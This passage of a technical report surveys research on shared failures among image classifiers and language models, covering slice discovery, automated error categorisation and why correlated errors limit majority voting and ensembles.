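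The study covered 2,200 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. Some were trained on ImageNet's labels, some on larger datasets, some without labels, and some with methods meant to improve robustness. Texture, subcategory and occlusion hurt accuracy most in every group, and the differences between the groups were small. For example, models trained without labels were slightly less affected by all three factors. Among 209 models examined more closely, overall accuracy was a good predictor of accuracy on each factor.

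Training can still change a model's weak points. Among several ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed and in how strongly training altered the pictures' colours, those trained with stronger alterations handled unusual colours and lighting better but unusual poses worse. Blurring the training pictures helped with texture but also made unusual poses harder.

The highest possible error ratio depends on a model's accuracy. A model with 50% accuracy has a maximum ratio of 2, which it reaches if it is wrong on every image with the factor. For a model with 84% accuracy, the maximum is 6.25. Similar ratios are therefore easiest to interpret when the models have similar accuracy.

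Some factors also have very few images. For example, occlusion by another object is the main factor in only 80. If a model with 16% error overall fails on a third of these, the 95% interval for its ratio runs from about 1.4 to 2.7. Adding more models doesn't narrow this interval, because every model is tested on the same 80 images. If those images happen to be hard for some other reason, all 2,200 models will seem to have trouble with occlusion.

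The annotations are limited because only one person described each image. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's own labels were least reliable for much the same factors on which the best models did poorly, so part of the shared weakness may come from the labels. Because the images come from the same source as the training data, the results describe errors without a distribution shift, which may differ from errors after one.

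### One change at a time in generated images

A photograph with an unusual texture may also have an unusual background or a wrong label. To change one thing at a time, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each ImageNet class, they used the training images to teach the generator a new "word" that stands for the class as it looks in ImageNet. They then combined this word with a description of a change, such as "in the grass", and used CLIP to discard pictures that lacked either the object or the change. They compared each classifier's accuracy on these pictures with its accuracy on generated pictures without the change.

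Plates show why the new words were necessary. When the researchers asked the generator for "a photo of a plate in the grass", a ResNet-50 classified only 2% of the pictures correctly. The cause was that the generator had drawn empty plates, while ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. With the learned word, accuracy was 90% for plates without a specified setting, 75% for plates in the grass and 6% for empty plates. The researchers also photographed real plates with and without food, and the results confirmed that emptiness, rather than grass, caused the failures.

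Vendrow and colleagues tested a range of classifiers on 23 such shifts. For each shift, they measured the average loss of accuracy and the slope of the line relating accuracy on changed pictures to accuracy on unchanged ones. Putting objects in water and putting them under studio lighting caused similar losses, but the slope was higher for water. Models that did better on unchanged pictures also did better on objects in water, but their advantage was smaller under studio lighting. Lighting changes generally had lower slopes than background changes. A weakness with a low slope is more likely to remain as models improve.

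The results of these tests depend on the image generator and on CLIP, which filtered the pictures. CLIP rejected about 40% of the pictures of objects in water, compared with 7% of the unchanged ones. If it rejected pictures of objects that were hard to recognise, the remaining pictures would understate the loss of accuracy. The researchers also left out any class with fewer than five remaining pictures, so the results for difficult shifts cover fewer classes.

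### Rules that classify each error

Mistaking a whistle for perfume is a worse error than mistaking a French horn for a cornet, but this report has so far counted all errors equally. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that tries six explanations for each of a model's wrong answers, from the least severe to the most, and assigns the first one that fits.

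| Explanation | Example | How the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes | "tusker" for an African elephant | a list of classes that include or equal others |
| Several valid labels | "barn" for a picture labelled "ox" that shows both | extra labels that people have added |
| Fine-grained confusion | "cornet" for a French horn | 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse |
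| Object outside the vocabulary | "rock beauty", a fish, for a similar fish that has no ImageNet class | CLIP compares the picture with training images and possible names |
| Untypical example | an unusual-looking whistle | a short list that experts compiled |
| Spurious correlation | "ski" for a ski mask in the Alps, with no skis in sight | 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in other pictures |

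Any error that fits none of these explanations counts as a severe failure. The first two explanations cover cases where the model's answer was acceptable and the label was at fault.

The researchers ran the program on 962 models. Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of the models' errors under the original labels. As accuracy rose, the proportion of severe failures fell. For manufactured objects, it fell about three times as fast once models passed roughly 80% accuracy. For the best models, the program could explain up to 95% of the errors under the original labels, and up to 85% of those left after allowing for overlapping classes and missing labels. If a model is wrong on 10% of images under the original labels, and the program explains 95% of these errors, severe failures affect about 0.5% of all images.

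After these corrections, fine-grained confusion accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% of those on manufactured objects. Spurious correlations made up a growing share of the errors on objects as models improved, reaching 15% for the best ones. A model's accuracy predicted its mix of errors well, whatever its architecture or size. But at the same accuracy, models trained on larger collections had a smaller proportion of severe failures.

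Faulty labels can make models seem to share failures, as mistaken answer keys do for language models. Peychev and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong. They also cite an expert review of 676 supposed mistakes by two leading models, which found that 298 were correct or ambiguous answers, or had a faulty label.

The results differ on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that researchers selected because ResNet-50 networks misclassified them. Of the 962 models, 801 classified less than 30% of these images correctly. The program could explain at most half of the best models' errors. Fine-grained confusion accounted for no more than 47% of the errors on living things, and spurious correlations explained up to 6.2% of the errors on objects. The share of errors that were severe again fell as models became more accurate.

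Some of this contrast comes from how ImageNet-A was made. Its creators chose clear pictures of single objects from distinct classes, which left few errors with a mild explanation, and Peychev and colleagues did not apply their rules for multiple labels and atypical examples. The selection also guarantees that ResNet-50s share many failures on this set, so the low scores of other models are more informative than a high overlap between ResNet-50s would be.

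The program's categories don't always match expert judgement. Experts had explained 378 errors of a large vision transformer, and the program labelled 62 as severe failures. For the other 316, its category matched the experts' 73% of the time. Random matching would give about 52%, because both sorted most errors into fine-grained confusion. Of the 52 errors that experts attributed to spurious correlations, the program assigned only seven to that category. The reported rise in spurious correlations is therefore less certain than the fall in severe failures. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 disagreements themselves and considered the experts clearly right in only 32, so some of the differences are a matter of opinion.

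### A shared weakness without shared failures

Each of these studies compares error rates or proportions of errors, which can be identical even if two models fail on different images. Suppose a test of 1,000 images includes a slice of 100 in which something partly hides the object. Models A and B each fail on 40 images in the slice and on 10% of the other 900. Each is wrong on 40% of the slice and 13% of the whole test, so both have an error ratio of 3.1 for the slice. But they could share anywhere from zero to 40 of their failures within it.

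| Images in the slice that both get wrong | Failure overlap | Kappa | A's failures that B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 40 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0 | 24 |
| 38 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 2 |

If the failures are independent, about 16 coincide and kappa is 0. If 38 coincide, the models agree on 96 of the 100 images, compared with 52 expected by chance, and kappa is 0.92.

In every row, hidden objects quadruple both models' error rates, so in that sense the models share a weakness. But they might fail on different images, one when something covers an animal's head and the other when something covers its legs. A comparison over the whole test could also miss the weakness, because kappa for all 1,000 images is only 0.07 if the models' failures are independent both inside and outside the slice. Researchers have to compare the models' results on each image in the slice to find out whether a shared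 weakness produces shared failures.

### Slices that an algorithm discovers

Annotated factors and rules can reveal only weaknesses that somebody thought to include. Slice discovery methods instead search a model's errors for groups that nobody has named in advance. One widely cited method is Domino, as Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, describe. It takes a set of images and a model's results on them, and produces groups with many errors:

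1. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
2. A statistical clustering method groups images that resemble one another both in these numbers and in whether the model gets them wrong.
3. A further model describes each group in words.

Balancing the two kinds of resemblance is difficult. A group made up of all the model's errors would have an error rate of 100% but would not help explain what caused them.

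Gannamaneni and colleagues tested Domino on a vision transformer that was supposed to recognise a person in each of 202,599 celebrity portraits. Human labels for 40 attributes in each portrait let the researchers work out which combinations caused errors. Hats were the main problem, and the transformer was wrong on 69% of portraits of women in hats, compared with about 6% of all portraits. It often answered "artifact" for these, probably because it focused on the hat.

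Domino's top group contained 11,726 portraits, had an error rate of 62%, and included 64% of all the transformer's failures. But its overlap with each of the five worst known slices was at most 0.24, and its description was too general to help. The researchers argue that a single property is unlikely to explain so many failures. The description from another method in the same test did mention hats, but left out the other attributes that made them harder.

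Their own method starts from a list of attributes that matter for a task, such as age or clothing, and uses CLIP to label every image. The resulting slices are easy to understand, but the method can't find a weakness outside the list. CLIP's labelling mistakes can also make a weakness look less severe than it is. The transformer's error rate was only 38% on the portraits that CLIP labelled as women in hats, because many of those portraits didn't show women in hats. Correcting for CLIP's estimated reliability raised the figure to 61%, much closer to the true 69%.

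Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, begin with possible explanations and then test them. They study object detectors, which mark the position of each object in a picture:

1. A large language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". Another model describes objects in a sample of the pictures, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses.
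2. A model that handles both pictures and text scores how well each hypothesis fits each object, from 0 to 1.
3. The program keeps the objects that score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It moves along the list in overlapping groups, and fits a line in each to measure how fast errors increase with the score.
4. If the steepest of these lines exceeds a set slope, the program accepts the hypothesis as a weakness.

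The program outputs a list of descriptions, each with the objects that fit it best. In the published examples, it accepted dumpsters that look like trucks as a cause of errors. It rejected very distant cars because errors did not rise consistently with the score, and it had too few examples of cars hidden behind trees to test that description.

To evaluate the method, three experts defined 42 weaknesses from the pooled errors of four detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. On the detection part of this benchmark, an average of 73% of the ten best-fitting objects belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the strongest competitor. A language model judged 74% of the method's 102 hypotheses relevant to an expert slice, compared with 36% of the 3,666 slices the competitor produced by combining short tags.

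The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for objects outside the defined slices, which removed stray errors that could have led to false discoveries. The method can miss a weakness if neither the language model nor the sampled pictures suggest it. The benchmark was defined from the pooled errors of several detectors, so a high score does not show that all the detectors share each weakness.

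### Why discovered slices need fresh data

An algorithm that searches many groups and reports the worst ones will pick some that look bad only by chance. Suppose a model's true error rate is 20% on each of 1,000 groups of images, and the test contains 50 images from each group. The model should make about ten errors per group, but by chance about six groups will have 18 or more, an error rate of at least 36%. A search would report these six as weaknesses, even though the expected error rate on new images from them is still 20%.

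A group of images labelled "dogs on sofas" might by chance include several blurred photographs. Other models would also fail on the blurred ones, so testing them on the same images would make sofas look like a weakness that all the models share. New photographs of dogs on sofas would show whether the sofas matter.

Statistical corrections for the number of hypotheses help with part of this. When Zhang and colleagues added such a correction to their test, the results stayed stable. But a correction applies to the images already collected, and it can't show that a description names the wrong property of those images.

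The simplest remedy is to divide the test set before the search, then find slices in one half and measure their error rates in the other. A stronger test is to collect new images that fit a slice's description, without looking at any model's answers. If a model gets 40 of 100 new images wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 30% to 50%, which is narrow enough to distinguish a real weakness from an ordinary error rate of 20%. To show that many models share the weakness, researchers should also test models that were not used to find it, as Li's study of objects on unusual backgrounds did.

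Generated images, which Wiles and colleagues used for this purpose, are a cheaper source of new data. But the empty plates show that a generator can introduce differences of its own, so real photographs are still useful as a final check.

### Errors of language models

Language models produce longer answers, which can fail at any step, but a slice can still begin with a single mistake. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, possibly because the model associates cold places with the north. In their method, a person confirms whether selected examples belong to the same slice.

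Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, apply the idea to many models at once. ErrorMap is the procedure, and ErrorAtlas is the list of error categories that it produced. The procedure uses a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to analyse the wrong answers:

1. The analysing model receives a question, a wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models.
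2. It lists what a correct solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each requirement, and gives a short name to the first major error.
3. It groups these names into categories, working through them in batches and revising the categories as it goes.
4. It assigns every error to one category. Repeating the last two steps within a category produces subcategories.

One question in the study asked for all positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found the three possible orders of 10, 10 and 1, but gave only one of them as its final answer. The analysing model labelled the error "Incomplete solution set". In a test score, this would count as a failure in mathematics, although the model did most of the mathematics correctly.

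ErrorAtlas covers 83 models and 35 datasets on general knowledge, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and derived 17 categories from them. The table shows the six most common.

| Category | Share of errors | Models | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% | 82 | 31 |
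| Misinterpreted instructions | 11.5% | 70 | 27 |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% | 56 | 25 |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% | 56 | 21 |
| Computation error | 8.5% | 54 | 22 |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% | 76 | 23 |

(The paper's main list, which is supposed to run from most to least common, puts logical reasoning first, but its detailed counts give the order shown here.)

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think omissions and misread instructions are under-studied, given how common they are. On three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, they found that about 44% of the errors, including miscalculations, omissions and counting errors, had little to do with reasoning.

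The fact that 82 of the 83 models omitted something at least once is weaker evidence of a common flaw than it sounds. The sample contains about 85 errors per model on average, and 13 of those would be omissions if every model had the same mix of errors. Nearly every model would therefore have at least one omission even if some omitted things much less often than others. A comparison on one benchmark found that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite left out required content most often and made the fewest formatting errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku made relatively more logical errors and Mixtral 8x22B more computation errors. All three models are now old.

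ErrorAtlas also can't show whether models fail on the same questions. If researchers independently sample 10% of each model's failures, a question that both models fail has only a 1% chance of appearing in both samples. Measuring the overlap within a category would require analysing all the failures of both models.

### How reliable the labels are

Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, did most of the checking. It accepted 89% of the individual error descriptions behind ErrorAtlas. In a separate test, it was given an error with its assigned category and a randomly chosen alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. That test is fairly easy, since guessing would be right half the time and a random alternative is often plainly wrong. Choosing between "missing required element" and "misinterpreted instructions" for an answer that ignores part of a question would be harder.

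The researchers also repeated the descriptions with reworded instructions and compared 100 of the results by hand. In 45% of cases the descriptions expressed the same idea, in 30% they differed only in how specific they were, and in 25% they were of different errors. A quarter of the individual labels may therefore depend on the wording of the instructions, though the overall proportions could be more stable if the changes cancel out.

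The categories were fairly stable when the same analysing model was given a larger sample and reworded instructions, matching 88% of the original ones. With a smaller model and half the data, the match fell to 52%, although eight of the ten most common categories still appeared. The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the analysing model, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is somewhat circular. They argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, but say this may not always hold.

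### Whether categories match causes

In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. They distinguish individual errors, which researchers can observe, from the underlying causes, which researchers can't observe directly. Categories such as those in ErrorAtlas fall between the two. These categories depend on how finely someone chooses to divide the errors, and nobody has measured how faithfully they represent the causes.

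How errors are sorted depends on choices made in designing each method. ErrorMap limits the number of categories and attributes each failure to its first major error, even if several mistakes contributed. Peychev and colleagues' program always uses the mildest explanation, so a different order of rules would give a different mix of error types. Chegini and Feizi included only unusual backgrounds in their list. If researchers sort all models' errors with the same system, its biases affect every model's results in the same way and may look like a weakness that the models share.

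Sorting errors can still help researchers decide what to test. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that letting a language model run code can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion and counting, which are three separate categories in ErrorAtlas. If code removed all three kinds of error in a group of models, the errors would probably share one cause, difficulty carrying out calculations. If it removed the arithmetic errors of one model but not another's, the second model might be setting up the calculation wrongly, in which case the arithmetic category would contain two different weaknesses.

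## What shared failures do to systems that combine models

Developers often combine models in the hope that one will be right where another is wrong. The simplest method is a majority vote, in which the system gives the answer that most of its models choose. Shared failures remove much of the benefit, and in several recent tests of language models a majority vote did no better than the best single model.

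### How hard inputs weaken a vote

Suppose three models each fail on 7.8% of inputs, and a vote fails whenever at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the vote fails with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, where e is the error rate of each model. This comes to 1.7%.

The result is very different in the earlier example of unequal difficulty, where each model fails on 2% of the easy inputs (90% of the total) and 60% of the hard ones. Each model still fails on 7.8% of all inputs, but the vote now fails on 6.6%. Voting cuts the error rate on easy inputs from 2% to 0.1%, but raises it from 60% to 65% on hard inputs, where most of the models are usually wrong and outvote any that are right.

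Adding more models doesn't help. With fifteen, the vote fails on 7.9% of inputs, slightly more than a single model does. With a very large number, it fails on every hard input, and hard inputs are 10% of the total.

These figures are based on the assumption that all the wrong models give the same answer, as they must when there are only two possible answers. If three of five models give three different wrong answers, the two correct models still have the most votes. A high same-wrong-answer rate removes this advantage.

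### The effective number of models

The cost of correlated errors is easiest to calculate for an average. If the errors of N models each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to groups of language models. The average of independent errors would have variance σ²/N, so the correlated group is worth a smaller number of independent models:

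effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The effective number of models falls from N when r is 0 to one when r is 1. As N grows, it approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, no number of models is worth more than two independent ones. The formula also applies to repeated attempts by one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent ones.

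*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for votes. It assumes that each model is wrong when a normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and that the models' scores have correlation r. If each model has error rate e, the vote's error rate can't fall below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − e)/√r), however many models vote. For example, if each model is wrong 20% of the time and r is 0.5, the limit is about 12%.

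The effective number of independent models can overstate how useful a group of models is. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the models' errors have a correlation of 0.42, so fifteen models count as 2.2 independent ones, but their majority vote is no better than a single model. The formula describes how much the share of failing models varies between inputs, but a majority vote also depends on whether that share exceeds half.

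### Copies of one model in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets whose traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The copies bet on questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Markets with 5 to 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy answering alone.

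The researchers also ran four small models from different families separately, without trading. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between different models the correlation was 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between copies to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They compared versions of the same model before and after this step.

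| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The last row is the least informative because that model started near 50% accuracy, which is what guessing would give, and guesses have uncorrelated errors. The two Tulu results are good evidence that preference training makes a model answer more consistently from run to run.

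These results do not show that preference training makes different developers' models err alike, because each comparison was between runs of a single model. Reducing the randomness of a model's answers has a similar effect. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls this randomness) from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation between Llama's runs from 0.54 to 0.85. Greater consistency means that asking the same model again adds little, but it isn't harmful in itself, and the larger Tulu model became ten percentage points more accurate.

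### Votes compared with the best single model

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then combined the rest in groups of three or five. A group passed a test if most of its programs did, and it counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. (The 0.88 may leave out some tests, since the paper's own counts imply that only 68% of the remaining programs passed all of them.)

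These gains were only 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have produced. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, which no combination of models beat. The best pair, which included GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. Some of the shortfall probably comes from hard tests, because the calculation for independent failures treats every test as equally difficult.

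The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as a grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Programs with few failed tests in common can therefore still have the same fault.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three other models also beat the vote. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

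Weak models alone don't explain this result, because a vote of fifteen models with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would have been right about 98% of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. Of the ten questions the fewest models got right, two depended on a document the models had not received, one concerned a ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an option with the contradictory figure "thirty percent (10%)".

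At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole knows the answers, because at least one of fifteen models guessing at random among four options would be right on 98.7% of questions.

The vote did beat the average model, which was right on about 75% of the questions. Voting can therefore protect a developer who doesn't know which model is best. Results from other tests are similar:

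- *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a vote among three models beat its strongest member in only 10% of groups. The share rose to 19% when the strongest member was chosen on separate questions, which removes the advantage of picking the winner after the fact.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about pictures. A vote was right on 86.7%, compared with 86.3% for the best model.

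### Why pairs of models understate joint failure

Researchers usually measure how similar a group's errors are by averaging the correlation over all pairs of models. This average can hide how often all the models fail on the same question. The table shows two invented groups of three models, tested on 100 questions. In both groups, each model fails on 20 questions and each pair shares 10 failures, so every pairwise measure of joint failure is the same for both groups.

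| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that all three fail | 0 | 10 |
| Questions that exactly two fail | 30 | 0 |
| Questions that exactly one fails | 0 | 30 |
| Questions on which most models are wrong | 30 | 10 |

Someone who could always pick out a right answer when at least one model gave it would make no errors with Group 1 but ten with Group 2. A vote does worse with Group 1, where it can be wrong on three times as many questions as with Group 2.

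Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%, and a simpler version that used only the average correlation predicted 2.1%.

Chen's explanation is that every model fails on a small share of questions. Suppose this share is π, and on the remaining questions each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is then π + (1 − π)aᵐ, which approaches π as m grows. Chen's statistical models don't include this fixed share, so the joint failure rate they predict falls towards zero as more AI models are added. On the maths problems, actual joint failures matched the prediction for pairs of AI models but were about 2.5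 times the prediction for all 67.

Seventeen joint failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for their rate is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4. Mistakes in the answer key or the automatic grading could also account for some of the 17. The best model scored only 84% on these problems, which is low for current models and makes such mistakes more plausible.

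Two other tests had even fewer joint failures. All 67 models failed the same 13 of 298 harder maths problems, and all 18 models in a smaller group failed the same five of 63 programming problems. Joint failures again exceeded the predictions, but with an interval of 2.6% to 17.6% for the joint failure rate in programming, the size of the excess is very uncertain.

Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures, because in a large group of models at least one is likely to guess correctly. On a set of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of them again without the options, there were ten that no model answered correctly.

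### When conditions change

A distribution shift can make a helpful vote harmful even if the models do not change. The table continues the example of easy and hard inputs and changes only their proportions.

| Share of hard inputs | One model fails | Vote of three fails | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 31% | 32% | 23% |
| 100% | 60% | 65% | 65% |

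Once more than about 28% of inputs are hard, the vote fails more often than a single model. A developer who tested the system only on the original mix would conclude that voting helps.

The programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested also failed together modestly more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The average score for shared failures was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8. The scores exaggerate the increase because they grow with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases.

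In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and compared two ways of building an ensemble. One combined ResNets from the same low-error basin of weight settings, which saves training time. The other combined ResNets that started from different random weights and ended up in different basins.

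Two ResNets from the same basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of the test pictures, compared with 10.5% for ResNets from different basins. Ensembles that combined the networks by voting were right on 71.2% of pictures when the members shared a basin and 77.5% when they didn't. Some of this gap could come from weaker individual members, since blending two networks' weights can lower accuracy even within a basin. The shift in this experiment was mainly between the two halves of the training data, so the result doesn't show how either ensemble would perform on pictures from a new source.

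Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, changed what language models could read before they answered. They gave 200 radiology questions to four groups of three models, first alone and then with documents retrieved from a medical reference site. The table shows how many answers the vote got wrong, and how many of these errors were unanimous, with all three models choosing the same wrong option. (The unanimous errors in the last row follow from the published averages.)

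| Group | Errors without documents | Of these, unanimous | Errors with documents | Of these, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models, three families | 27 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
| Large models, three families | 29 | 14 | 26 | 18 |
| Qwen models of three sizes | 40 | 15 | 35 | 11 |
| Mixed families and sizes | 40 | 9 | 27 | 12 |

Retrieval made the votes more accurate overall but did not make unanimous answers safer. Across the four groups, total errors fell from 136 to 116, while unanimous errors rose from 47 to 52. One possible reason for the rise is that every model received the same documents, so a misleading passage could mislead all of them. The changes are small enough to be partly due to chance, and unanimous errors fell in the Qwen group.

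Better evidence had a clearer effect. Unanimous errors fell to about 2% of questions when the models read clinicians' explanations, even with a distracting sentence added. But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote these explanations, so we can't expect the same benefit in real systems.

### Whether progress removes shared failures

A failure that every system shares affects people more than one they can avoid by switching systems. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined whether commercial systems stopped sharing failures as they improved. They used yearly tests from 2020 to 2022 of systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The tests covered three competing systems for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging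 whether a text is positive or negative.

The researchers looked at cases where one system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point. On average, only 10% of the inputs it newly got right were ones both competitors had failed, although such inputs made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. An error shared by all the systems was therefore only about a third as likely to be fixed as the average error.

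Improvements can also come with new shared failures. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's system made about 300 fewer errors on one set of texts. It fixed 78 errors that both competitors shared, but started failing on 78 other texts that both competitors got wrong. The number of texts that all three systems got wrong did not fall.

Hard inputs may explain much of this pattern, since any system should learn to handle them last. On face images, all the systems failed more often where human labellers disagreed about the emotion. But they also shared failures on some images where the labellers agreed, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared training data or components contributed, because the companies disclosed too little about their systems.

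Today's models are far more capable than these systems. A new model can reduce but not increase the number of questions that every available model fails, because the older models remain available. But users tend to move to the newest models, which may share more of their remaining errors. In the accounting test described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made few errors, but most were the same.

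### What helps

The best model alone is often more accurate than a vote and costs less to run. To identify that model, developers need labelled examples from the conditions in which they will use it.

Combining models trained on different data can help if they are about equally accurate, as ResNet-50 and ALIGN were on ImageNet. Chen compared votes among three similarly accurate language models with votes among three answers from the best single model. The mixed groups were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average on a general knowledge test. On maths problems the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen also tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, regardless of accuracy. On average, these groups' votes were less accurate than the best model in the group, by 10 points on the harder of two tests.

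Outsiders seldom know which language models were trained on different data. Even at the correlation of 0.40 that Begin and colleagues measured between families, any number of models would be worth at most 2.5 independent ones. Several models from one family can also skew a vote. *Hidden Clones* describes cases where the best model was right but was outvoted by related models that shared an error. Giving each family one vote would reduce this problem, but not the errors that different families share.

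Varying a model's instructions is cheaper but reduces shared failures less reliably. Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the copies fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Nogueira and colleagues found that asking for unconventional programs made almost no difference to shared failures. In *Model Capability Dominates*, giving each attempt at a competition maths problem a different strategy did not help either.

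Another option is a router, a program that chooses which model should answer each question. A router could in principle avoid following a wrong majority, but it has to predict which model will be right. Chen's trained router achieved only 9% of the possible gain, and the uncertainty range included zero. When Chen used a language model as the router, it sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

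Checks that don't depend on another model's opinion avoid shared errors more directly. Running a program can expose a fault that every model missed, if the tests cover it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* recommends examining the models' reasoning instead of counting their answers. But a language model that examines the reasoning may make the same mistake as the models it is checking, and adding more judges may not help. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

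Finally, developers can send inputs to a person when the models disagree. In the example with 10% hard inputs, three models disagree on about 12% of inputs. If a person resolves all of these correctly, the error rate falls from 7.8% to 2.2%, because only unanimous errors remain. This is a much larger improvement than voting offers, but it also depends on the mix of inputs. If a shift raises the share of hard inputs to 50%, people would have to check 39% of inputs, and the models would still be unanimously wrong on 11%.
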